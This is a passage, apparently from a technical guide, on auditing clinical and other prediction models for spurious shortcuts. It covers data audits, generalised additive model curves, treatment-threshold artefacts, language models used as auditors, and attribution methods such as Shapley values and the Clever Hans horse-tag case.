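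The finished diagram records the experts' assumptions, which may be wrong. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) describes such diagrams as a way to set out every prior assumption about a causal question. Writing the assumptions down lets other people dispute them.

### Writing down what to expect

Next, the reviewer asks the experts in which direction, and by roughly how much, each important input should affect the outcome. The reviewer dates their answers before anyone inspects the model.

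Writing down the expected relationships before inspecting the model matters because it is easy to explain a relationship after seeing it. In the 2015 pneumonia model, risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues offer some guesses about why. Retirement may explain the first jump, through changes in activity, insurance and access to care. The second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact. But if risk had dropped at 67, retirement could have explained that too, since retired people have more time to see a doctor.

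Odds are a convenient unit for rough sizes. The odds of death are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, so a 20% risk means odds of 0.25. The table shows an example list for five pneumonia inputs. The second and third columns are illustrative, and a real panel of doctors would write its own. The last column gives the published results of Caruana and colleagues, but a reviewer would leave it empty until later.

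| Input | Expected effect on the risk of dying if treated at home | What might distort the records | What the 2015 model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Rises through adult life; odds at 85 at least three times those at 50 | Doctors may treat very old patients less aggressively | Flat up to 50, then rising; odds at 86 about 1.9 times those below 50 |
| Asthma | Raises the odds by half or more | Early admission and intensive care | Lowers the risk |
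| Blood urea nitrogen | Little effect in the normal range (10–20); odds double above 50 | Doctors may test only patients who look ill | Low risk below 30, including at zero; higher from 50 to 200 |
| Temperature | Lowest risk near 37°C; odds double in extreme fever | Staff may treat a high fever at once | Low risk from 36°C to 40°C; above 41.5°C, odds at least 2.7 times higher |
| Cancer | Raises the odds at every age, most in the old | Some dying patients may never go to hospital | Raises the risk, most in the youngest patients |

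Asthma has the wrong sign. Cancer has the expected sign, but its effect varies with age in the opposite direction from the one listed, which Caruana and colleagues think reflects a difference between childhood and adult cancers. Age has the right shape but a smaller effect than the list predicts. Effect sizes are worth recording because treatment can shrink an effect without reversing it, as in the earlier example where only half of the asthmatics got intensive care.

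A difference in size is not necessarily an error, because inputs such as the number of other diseases may account for part of the effect of age. Caruana and colleagues note that the curves change when developers add or remove correlated inputs.

Listing the expected relationships takes expert time, and the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. Forty-six inputs are manageable, but they form 1,035 pairs, and the readmission model had 3,956 inputs. The reviewer therefore has to choose the inputs and pairs that matter most for the decision. Experts may also disagree, or agree on something false. For images, individual pixels have no expected direction of effect, so the list has to say which parts of the image should affect the prediction and which should not.

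### Examining the data

The data audit begins with who is in the dataset and how they got there. For example, van Geloven and colleagues consider a covid-19 app whose users report their activities and infections. Suppose people who exercise little and people with symptoms are both more likely to use the app. Among users, exercise would then be associated with infection even if it had no effect on it, so the app's data would be a poor basis for advice on exercise.

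The reviewer also asks who assigned the labels and by what rule, since the rule may differ between sites, as it did for the pneumonia X-rays at Mount Sinai.

Reviewers also need to know what happened to people between the measurement and the outcome. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people started taking during those ten years. A patient may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar patients later went on statins.

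A table that counts the people in each group who received each treatment will reveal some of these problems. In the interview, Caruana described a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart diseases. If staff always follow the policy, the table will show no untreated patients with those diseases, and no amount of training on the hospital's records can show what would happen without the aspirin.

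Missing values also need checking. The pneumonia data has ambiguous zeros for heart rate too, which is zero for 91% of patients. Caruana and colleagues investigated an odd curve in their finished model and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120. A histogram of the raw data would have shown this before training.

Caruana's slides recommend giving missing values a unique code rather than filling them in with estimates. This lets a reviewer see how the model handles them, but the model can still use the absence of a value as a cue.

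Most of this work consists of counting and of talking to the people who entered the data. It will miss anything that nobody recorded or remembers, such as how quickly each pneumonia patient got treatment.

### Predicting the site, device or date

Some tests need the data but not the finished model. One such test trains a separate model to predict facts about how each example was produced, such as the hospital, device or year. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors at the US Food and Drug Administration, turns this into a general procedure called G-AUDIT. The procedure measures two properties of each recorded attribute.

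The first, utility, is how much the attribute reveals about the label. It rests on mutual information,

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$, in bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute $A$ is known. Take the earlier invented example of two hospitals with 100 images each, 40 of them positive at one and 5 at the other. The uncertainty is 0.77 bits without knowing the hospital and 0.63 bits with it, so the hospital removes about 18% of the uncertainty. Drenkow and colleagues adjust for chance and scale the result so that an attribute that matches the label perfectly scores 1.

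The other property, detectability, is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both. If the disease changes the image, a network might guess the hospital by recognising the disease, so the researchers train separate networks on the positive and negative cases.

They applied the procedure to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

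| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the original image dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. The networks could recover these dimensions even though the researchers had resized every image to the same format.

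Even a utility of 0.05 can be enough to cause a large drop in performance. Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images that matched the label to a chosen degree. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it on others where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of the real attributes, AUC fell by about 0.2. This was a deliberate worst case, since the mark was always visible and the test images were designed so that any reliance on it would lead to errors.

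The same procedure works on text. In 5,201 extracts from clinical notes, annotated for language that stigmatises patients, medical specialty was more informative about the label than race or sex in two of the three tasks. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, warns that reviewers who check only legally protected categories may miss subtler shortcuts. Specialty also overlapped with sex and race in these notes, because all the obstetrics patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

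In the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were flags for missing values, such as a missing temperature. Others were treatments, including ventilators and drugs such as norepinephrine. Whether a model should use these attributes depends on the decision it will inform. Drenkow and colleagues leave that judgment to domain experts, because a genuine cause of the outcome also scores high on both measures.

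The procedure requires training several models per attribute, but developers need to do this only once for each dataset, however many models they later build on it. It does not show that any of those later models uses the attribute, and it cannot test unrecorded attributes.

### Removing the part that should matter

A reviewer can run a partial-input test without first listing suspected spurious features. The reviewer removes the part of each input that should determine the label and trains a model on what remains. If the model beats chance, something in the remaining input predicts the label.

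Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on full images, on images with the lungs blacked out and on images showing only the lungs. Because the outline of the blacked-out area could reveal the shape of the lungs, they also made versions with rectangular masks.

For effusion (fluid around the lungs), every version, including the networks given nothing from inside the rectangle, had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on test images masked in the same way. For pneumonia, the lowest AUC was 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the angle of the X-ray had an AUC of 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks were using more than that information.

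Some signs of disease may lie outside the lungs, so the researchers gave a sample of images to a radiology resident with five years' experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of 35 cases, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks trained on images without lungs scored only 0.51 to 0.63 on intact X-rays from another collection, so what they had learned was mostly specific to PadChest.

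The test can also give false reassurance, because cutting out the relevant region also removes any misleading cue inside it. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On a set of 1,345 photographs of the retina, networks trained without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 with a rectangle removed, which is close to guessing. Networks trained on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78. But when Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area for only one of the two diagnoses, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. These networks were sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

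Marking the relevant region in every image takes much more work than training the extra networks. PadChest already had lung outlines produced by software, but some were wrong. For tabular data and text, the reviewer has to decide which inputs or words are relevant.

### Beer drinking and knee X-rays

Another way to find out how much a network can predict from irrelevant cues is to train it to predict something the input should not reveal. In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained ResNet18, a fairly small standard image network, to predict from a knee X-ray alone whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

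Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for refried beans. The researchers do not believe that knees show what people drink, but they also rule out chance as the explanation.

The clinic is one likely cue. In an earlier paper on the same X-ray collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet18 that identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between centres. But the clinic alone could explain the result only if beer drinking differed greatly between centres. With two equally large centres, a network that recognised only the centre would score 0.73 if 73% of patients drank beer at one and 27% at the other. It seems more likely that the network combined several weaker cues.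 Knee X-rays may also show something of a person's sex and build, which could differ between drinkers and abstainers.

Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, says that attempts to remove cues one at a time were only marginally successful because the networks picked up other patterns instead. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers add that showing a network can learn such a cue does not prove that it uses the cue when trained for another task.

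A reviewer can borrow the design by picking an implausible label from the patient records and training the same kind of network to predict it. The score is a rough measure of how well unlisted cues together can predict a label, although it does not identify those cues. If a network can score 0.73 when predicting beer consumption, a score of 0.73 for a proposed new sign of disease in the same X-rays is weak evidence that the disease shows in the knee.

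## Reading models whose parts can be inspected

A reviewer can most easily tell which of the relationships in the data a model has learned when the model is a sum of separate contributions, one for each input. The reviewer can then plot each contribution and compare it with the list of expected relationships.

### Adding up curves

Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so unless someone first divides the input into ranges, it cannot represent a risk that is high at both ends of a scale and low in the middle. A generalised additive model replaces the weight with a curve:

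$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

In the pneumonia data, $y$ is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so $E[y]$ is the probability of death, $p$. The baseline $\beta_0$ is the same for every patient. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of input $x_j$ into a contribution to the prediction. The function $g$ converts the probability to a scale on which contributions add up, here the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

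Caruana and colleagues shift each curve up or down so that it averages zero over the training patients. A value above zero then means above-average risk, and a developer can delete a curve without biasing the predictions overall.

To turn a curve into a probability, start from the overall death rate of 10.86%, which is −2.11 in log-odds. The age curve in their pneumonia model is at +0.35 for an 86-year-old. If the patient's other inputs cancel out, the total is −1.76, and

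$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.76}} \approx 14.7\%$$

For a 40-year-old, the curve is at −0.27, and the same calculation gives a risk of 8.5%. How many percentage points a contribution adds or subtracts depends on the starting risk. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises a risk of 10.9% to about 25% and a risk of 50% to 73%.

Some effects depend on two inputs at once, such as a cancer that matters more at one age than another. A second version of the model, called GA2M, adds terms for pairs of inputs:

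$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

A reviewer can view each pair as a heat map. To choose the pairs, the training program first fits all the single curves, then ranks the possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia model has 46 single curves and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 plots.

The most widely used software for such models is the explainable boosting machine. It builds each curve from many small decision trees that each use only one input. Training cycles through the inputs, and every new tree corrects some of the error left by earlier trees. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which introduces the method to people who work with satellite images, explains that the corrections are small so that the order of the inputs makes little difference. A tree gives the same output for a whole range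 of input values, so the finished curves consist of steps.

### The pneumonia records, read again

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained these models on the records from the 1990s project, with the same division into training and test patients.

| Method | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
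| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | 0.783 |

The two methods that combine hundreds of trees, and have no readable parts, did no better than the readable additive model on pneumonia, and the better of the two matched it on readmission. Part of the additive model's improvement over logistic regression came from its curves. Doctors in the 1990s had divided age and the other measurements into ranges by hand. When the researchers gave the additive model those ranges instead of the original numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

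The model had learned that asthma lowers risk, as the rule learner had two decades earlier. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, which nobody on the earlier project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, and they recommend investigating before removing or editing the terms. (Such edits need no retraining, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) points out for a model in engineering.)

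### How to read a curve

The 2015 findings suggest examining each curve's sign first, then its general shape, any jumps, any stretch without data, the value that stands for "missing", and finally the error bars.

A reviewer can check the sign most quickly for inputs with only two values, such as asthma, by seeing whether "yes" raises or lowers the risk. The size of an effect with the wrong sign also matters. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimated from the same records that asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. Asthma became the famous example, but the chest pain error was larger and went unnoticed. For a patient at average risk, the chest pain term alone cuts the predicted risk from 10.9% to below 8%.

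For continuous inputs, the reviewer compares the whole curve with what the experts wrote down. Lengerich and colleagues observe that a valley is usually harmless, because many measurements have a healthy range with danger on either side. A hill, where risk peaks at an intermediate value and then falls, more often means that something else in the records is lowering the risk. The pneumonia curve for creatinine has a valley around 1 mg/dL, which is a healthy level, and a hill around 3.5 mg/dL. Above 5 mg/dL the curve falls, although such levels indicate advanced kidney failure.

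The next feature to look for is a sudden jump, particularly at a round number or an age with social or administrative meaning. The body does not change abruptly on a birthday, so the jumps in risk at 67 and 86 in the 2015 model need an explanation from outside biology or from the way the model was trained. Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining on a different sample of patients to see whether the jump at 86 reappears.

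A flat stretch of a curve may mean that risk is constant there or that the model had no data for that range. The heart-rate curve barely changes between 40 and 120 beats a minute, the range for which the records hold no values. If a hospital that records every heart rate adopted the model, most of its patients would fall in this range, where the prediction rests on a guess. Caruana and colleagues recommend printing a patient histogram under each curve.

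The reviewer then finds the value that stands for "missing" and checks the risk the model assigns to it. The pneumonia model assigns low risk to a breathing rate of zero and to a blood urea nitrogen of zero. Missing values are harder to spot when a developer has filled them in with an average. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) reports a sharp drop in risk in an intensive-care model at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors seldom take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had replaced the missing results with the average, 332. A patient whose true value was 332 would get the same undeserved reduction in predicted risk.

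Error bars are the last thing to check, because they can show that an apparent finding may be noise. Caruana and colleagues trained the pneumonia model on 100 random resamples of the patients, and their error bars show one standard deviation across the resulting curves. Risk appears to fall above age 100, but few patients were over 95, and the bars there are wide enough that risk could be constant. The same applies to the wobble between three and eight in the curve for the number of other diseases a patient has.

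Narrow bars do not make a relationship safe to use, since the asthma effect would reappear in every new sample from the same hospitals.

### Dips where treatment begins

A jump at a round number may appear because doctors start a treatment there. In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 10% at a creatinine of 2 mg/dL to 30% at 6. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat everyone above 4. The recorded risk climbs to 20% just below 4, drops to 10% just above it and reaches only 15% at 6. A model trained on these records would rank a patient at 6 as safer than one at 3.9. If some doctors start treatment earlier and others later, the recorded risk rises and then falls gradually instead of dropping suddenly at 4.

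Lengerich and colleagues looked for cliffs and hills in three sets of intensive-care records, collected at one hospital over three decades. The newest set covers 76,540 hospital stays. Blood sodium is normally between 135 and 145 mEq/L, and the risk of death rose on both sides of that range, as expected. But in all three sets the risk started to fall at 150, and patients above 155 died less often than patients at 145, after adjustment for the other inputs. In the newest records, the risk was highest when creatinine was between 3 and 5 mg/dL and much lower at higher levels.

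The hospital's treatment records fit this explanation. Patients received more water and electrolytes once their sodium reached about 150. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. Some artefacts in the older records, the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, are smoother in the newer ones, though a jump at 80 remains.

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that the dips could help guide treatment as well as correct models. If treatment makes the sickest patients safer than those with middling values, perhaps doctors should treat the latter sooner. The curves alone cannot establish this. For example, people on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, which would also lower the right-hand end of the curve. The researchers acknowledge that only prospective studies can show a causal link between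 the thresholds and deaths.

They also automated the search, with one test for each pattern. To test for a cliff, a program draws a second version of the curve, $\tilde f$, with a straight line across the suspected jump, and calculates

$$T = \log P(Y \mid X, f) - \log P(Y \mid X, \tilde f)$$

where $X$ is the patients' inputs and $Y$ is what happened to them. A large $T$ means that the version with the jump explains the deaths better. To find hills, the other test looks for places where the slope changes from rising to falling, and it ignores valleys. Both tests repeat the calculation on resampled patients to measure the uncertainty.

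Some dips, however, come from the training algorithm. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of additive model on the oldest of these intensive-care datasets. The tree-based models had dips in risk at systolic blood pressures of about 175, 200 and 225, which the researchers attributed to treatment thresholds. In a later experiment, they kept the patients' inputs but generated new outcomes from a model with a smooth blood-pressure curve. The tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so two of the three supposed thresholds could appear without any treatment effect. The sodium and creatinine findings are stronger because the treatment records support them.

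### Different curves, equal accuracy

The same study raises a broader problem, which is that additive models can predict equally well and have very different curves. One of its datasets, known as COMPAS, describes 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, and the models predict who will reoffend. Three training methods reached AUCs of 0.745, 0.743 and 0.742. The first showed no effect of race, while the second, which uses smooth curves called splines, showed a strong one. The third showed no effect of how long the defendant had been held, while in the spline model the risk rose steeply with length of stay. (Chang and colleagues note that splines extrapolate too confidently where there are few cases.)

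Correlated inputs are one reason for this. Take the extreme case of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal. The following three models then make identical predictions:

$$0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 \qquad\quad 0.8x_1 + 0x_2 \qquad\quad 1.2x_1 - 0.4x_2$$

In the first, the inputs share the effect. In the second, $x_2$ appears irrelevant, and in the third it appears protective. No amount of data can distinguish the three if the inputs are exact copies. Real inputs seldom are, so data do narrow the choice, but the training method can still affect how much of the effect each input gets.

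Chang and colleagues demonstrated this with two versions of the explainable boosting machine. The standard version cycles through the inputs in turn, so correlated inputs share the effect. The greedy version always adds the tree that reduces the error most, so it assigns most of the effect to a few strong inputs. On the Florida data, the greedy version showed little or no effect of race and the standard version showed a much larger one, although their overall errors differed by only 0.5%. The greedy model may well have picked up racial differences through other inputs. A flat curve for race is therefore no evidence that a model treats racial groups alike, and a reviewer has to compare the predictions for the groups directly.

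Caruana and colleagues argued that the fine detail in their curves was probably real because their spline model, which was smoother, scored closer to logistic regression. But when Chang and colleagues tuned a spline model on the same pneumonia data, it scored 0.852 and the explainable boosting machine scored 0.853, so accuracy there gives no reason to prefer the jagged curves to the smooth ones.

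These disagreements are about the data, and each curve is still an exact account of how its own model computes a prediction, which is what a reviewer of a finished model needs first. To check whether a surprising dip reflects something about patients, the developers can train a second kind of additive model on the same records and see whether the dip remains. The second model should be able to learn jumps, because splines missed both the drop at 332 and the dips in the blood pressure curve.

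### More curves than anyone can read

The readmission model has 4,456 terms, which would take 74 hours to read at a minute each. One shortcut Caruana and colleagues suggest is to sort the terms by importance, for example by how much the AUC falls without each term. Sorting by AUC puts the rarest conditions at the bottom, because a term that affects 20 patients hardly changes the AUC however wrong it is. Sorting by the largest contribution a term makes to any single patient's prediction moves such terms back up. The researchers favour combining several measures.

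The other shortcut is to read the model one patient at a time, since usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one person. For the cancer patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the six largest terms together added just over 1.5 to the log-odds, which more than quadrupled the odds. Reading the model this way works well for explaining a prediction, but it reveals an error only if the reviewer picks a patient the error affects.

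### Having a language model look for surprises

A language model can review thousands of curves, and its training data includes a great deal of medical text. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, tried this with GPT-4 on the pneumonia data. They converted each curve to text as a list of intervals, each with its contribution and error bounds. Because the full set of curves was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, they gave it one curve at a time and instructed it to point out anything abnormal. GPT-4 then combined its notes into a list for the whole model.

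GPT-4 flagged the falls in risk at very high creatinine and sodium, and a fall at heart rates from 170 to 200. It also flagged that some patients had negative levels of albumin, a blood protein, which is impossible. Its list of the six most surprising inputs wrongly included systolic blood pressure. Risk falls as systolic pressure rises, which is expected because very low blood pressure is a well-known danger in pneumonia. The list did not include asthma, chest pain or chronic lung disease.

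The paper gives examples but no score, and one example shows how easy it is to misread log-odds. When asked for an 82-year-old's risk, GPT-4 converted the age contribution of 0.29 directly to a probability of 57.2%. The researchers accepted this as correct, but the calculation leaves out the baseline. Including the baseline gives a risk of about 14%.

GPT-3.5, an older model, failed more seriously. When asked for surprises without being shown any curves, it invented five, including effects of smoking and of the season, neither of which is among the 46 inputs. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to look at. A language model may also have been trained on papers about a well-known dataset, and could then repeat published surprises without finding them in the curves.

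Two studies from 2026 scored newer models against known answers. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in public data tables, such as a category with an unusually low average outcome, modelled on the asthma finding. Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about the tables by writing and running their own analysis code. They correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faults in the data, such as a disguised code for missing values, but only 41.9% of questions about how inputs affected the outcome. When the researchers also supplied ready-made summaries, including the fitted curves of an additive model, accuracy on the questions about inputs rose to 68.0%.

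This supports giving a language model the curves rather than the raw data. The test was easier than a real review in one respect, because the questions named the kind of pattern to look for. A typical one said that some input had a relationship that peaked in the middle, and asked which input it was and where the peak lay. (Several of the researchers, including Caruana, work for a company called Intelligible, and the summaries are their own proposal.)

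Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, set a more open task. They trained eight models on the records of stroke patients and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies reversed the effect of an established risk factor, which resembles the asthma error. Others had an artificial step in risk or underestimated the risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could only submit invented patients and look at the predictions, but this is enough to trace a curve point by point.

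It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on the flawed models and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

GPT-6 Astra reported 22.5 problems per run on explainable boosting machines, compared with 1.5 on logistic regression, probably because the boosting machines' curves are built from trees and are full of small steps. Across all the models, 60% of the checkable reports failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described steps that were real but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model.

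GPT-6 Astra also flagged 601 relationships in the unaltered models as unexpected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A reviewer therefore still has to check each flagged relationship against data.

Liu and Yang wrote a program that uses no language model, and it found all 24 flaws. They had designed it around the three kinds of flaw and given it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the same three kinds. It has not been tested on kinds of flaw that it wasn't told to look for.

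## Using explanations of opaque models

A deep neural network's predictions come from thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight stands for asthma or for a metal token on an X-ray. Reviewers of such models use post hoc explanations, which are calculations on a finished model that estimate what its predictions depend on. Unlike the curves of an additive model, these estimates can be wrong about the model itself.

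### Scoring each input

An attribution scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. For an image, the inputs are pixels, and software usually displays their scores as a heatmap.

The simplest attribution is a gradient map. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for a class such as "horse", the map gives pixel $i$ the value

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. A rate can be a poor guide to a contribution. Suppose the map is for a probability $p$ that the network computes from log-odds. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, a factor of 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only 0.001 when it is 99.9%. A cue that makes the network almost certain can therefore have a gradient near zero.

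*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, because gradients can differ sharply between images that look identical to people. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real one, which helps when the network is almost certain. Grad-CAM highlights regions instead of single pixels.

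Other methods change or hide inputs and record how the prediction responds. The best known uses Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ inputs. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when the inputs in the set $S$ keep this patient's values and the rest take values from other patients. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

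$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when input $i$ is added to the inputs in $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that $\phi_i$ is their average over every order in which the inputs could be added. The values $\phi_i$ for all the inputs add up to the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

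In an additive model without pair terms, an input's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the patient's value. Shapley values therefore allow a similar reading of models that cannot be separated into one curve per input. But the 46 pneumonia inputs have about 70 trillion subsets, so for most models the exact sum takes too much computation and software has to estimate it.

### Right about the model, wrong about the world

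Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. In reality, each milligram lowers it by 0.5 mmHg. The data contain the dose the nurse gave and the dose on the bill, which are nearly always the same, and the model happens to use only the bill:

$$f = 0.5 \times \text{billed dose}$$

The average dose is 10 mg. For one patient, both the given and the billed dose are 30 mg, so the model predicts a fall of 15 mmHg, compared with 5 on average. The Shapley values divide up the difference of 10 mmHg.

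| Inputs set to this patient's values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5 |
| Given dose only | 5 |
| Billed dose only | 15 |
| Both | 15 |

With two inputs, the formula averages two orders of joining:

$$\phi_{\text{given}} = \tfrac12(5-5) + \tfrac12(15-15) = 0$$

$$\phi_{\text{billed}} = \tfrac12(15-5) + \tfrac12(15-5) = 10$$

The gradients give the same result, 0 for the given dose and 0.5 for the billed dose. This describes the model correctly, because editing the given dose in the record would not change the prediction, but it gets the real causes backwards. Editing the bill does nothing to the patient, while giving 10 mg less would make the fall 5 mmHg smaller. A reviewer can use the result to predict that the model will fail wherever bills arrive late or contain errors, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the drug's dose doesn't matter.

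The result also depends on how the software fills in the other inputs. The second row of the table combines a given dose of 30 mg with bills from other patients, which produces combinations that rarely occur in real patients. Some versions of the method instead fill in values typical of patients who share the known inputs. A given dose of 30 mg then implies a bill for about 30 mg, the value in the second row becomes about 15, and each input gets a score of 5, so an input that the model ignores gets half the credit. Reviewers therefore need to know which version the software uses.

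Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show the same mistake in a business setting in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so they knew the true effect of every input, and trained a boosted-tree model to predict who would renew. According to the Shapley values, the three most important inputs were the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs a customer had reported. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, because people who need the product use it more and bother to report its problems.

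Unlike that finding, the one about advertising is not odd enough to make someone question it. The model predicted a higher chance of renewal when advertising spending was higher, although advertising had no effect in the simulation. The company spent more on customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, and both usage and upgrades affected renewal. Dillon and colleagues point out that a company could easily believe the result and discover the error only after raising its advertising budget. When they used a causal method that adjusts for usage and upgrades, they found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85). This adjustment was possible because the data included both confounders, but it could not have corrected for how much customers needed the product, which the data did not include.

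A low importance score can also mislead, as the given dose in the drug example shows. In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) ran experiments with nine variables whose causal structure he had set. Some inputs received low importance scores in random forests and neural networks even though they were strongly correlated with the outcome or helped cause it. This can happen when one input affects the outcome only through another, because a model that has the second gains nothing from the first. Vowels advises researchers looking for relevant variables to measure each one's association with the outcome separately, or to use methods designed to search for causal structure.

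### The horse photographs

The best-known discovery made with attributions comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both scored very well on the test images.

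The researchers explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and passes it back layer by layer. LRP divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. In the simplest version, neurons that contributed 3 units and 1 unit get three-quarters and one-quarter of the share. The pixel scores $R_p$ then add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

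On horse photographs, the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag naming their source. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested whether the classifiers relied on the tag. Cutting it out greatly reduced the Fisher classifier's confidence that the photograph showed a horse, but barely affected the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

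Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so the same study introduced spectral relevance analysis, a way to summarise thousands of them. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class and groups similar heatmaps, and a person then inspects each group. The Fisher classifier's horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One showed horses and riders, one showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs.

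The method also found a flaw in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The network takes square images, so software pads the edges of images that aren't square. On photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

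Grouping probably works best for a cue that appears in a fixed place in only some of the images. If every horse photograph had a tag, there would be no separate group to notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that grouping provides no statistical test of whether a pattern holds across the dataset. Its method divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings from different models.

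### Testing for a named concept

A heatmap shows where a network is sensitive, but it cannot distinguish a horse's colour from its shape. Concept tests ask about a property that people can name. The standard one, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), works in four steps:

1. The reviewer collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
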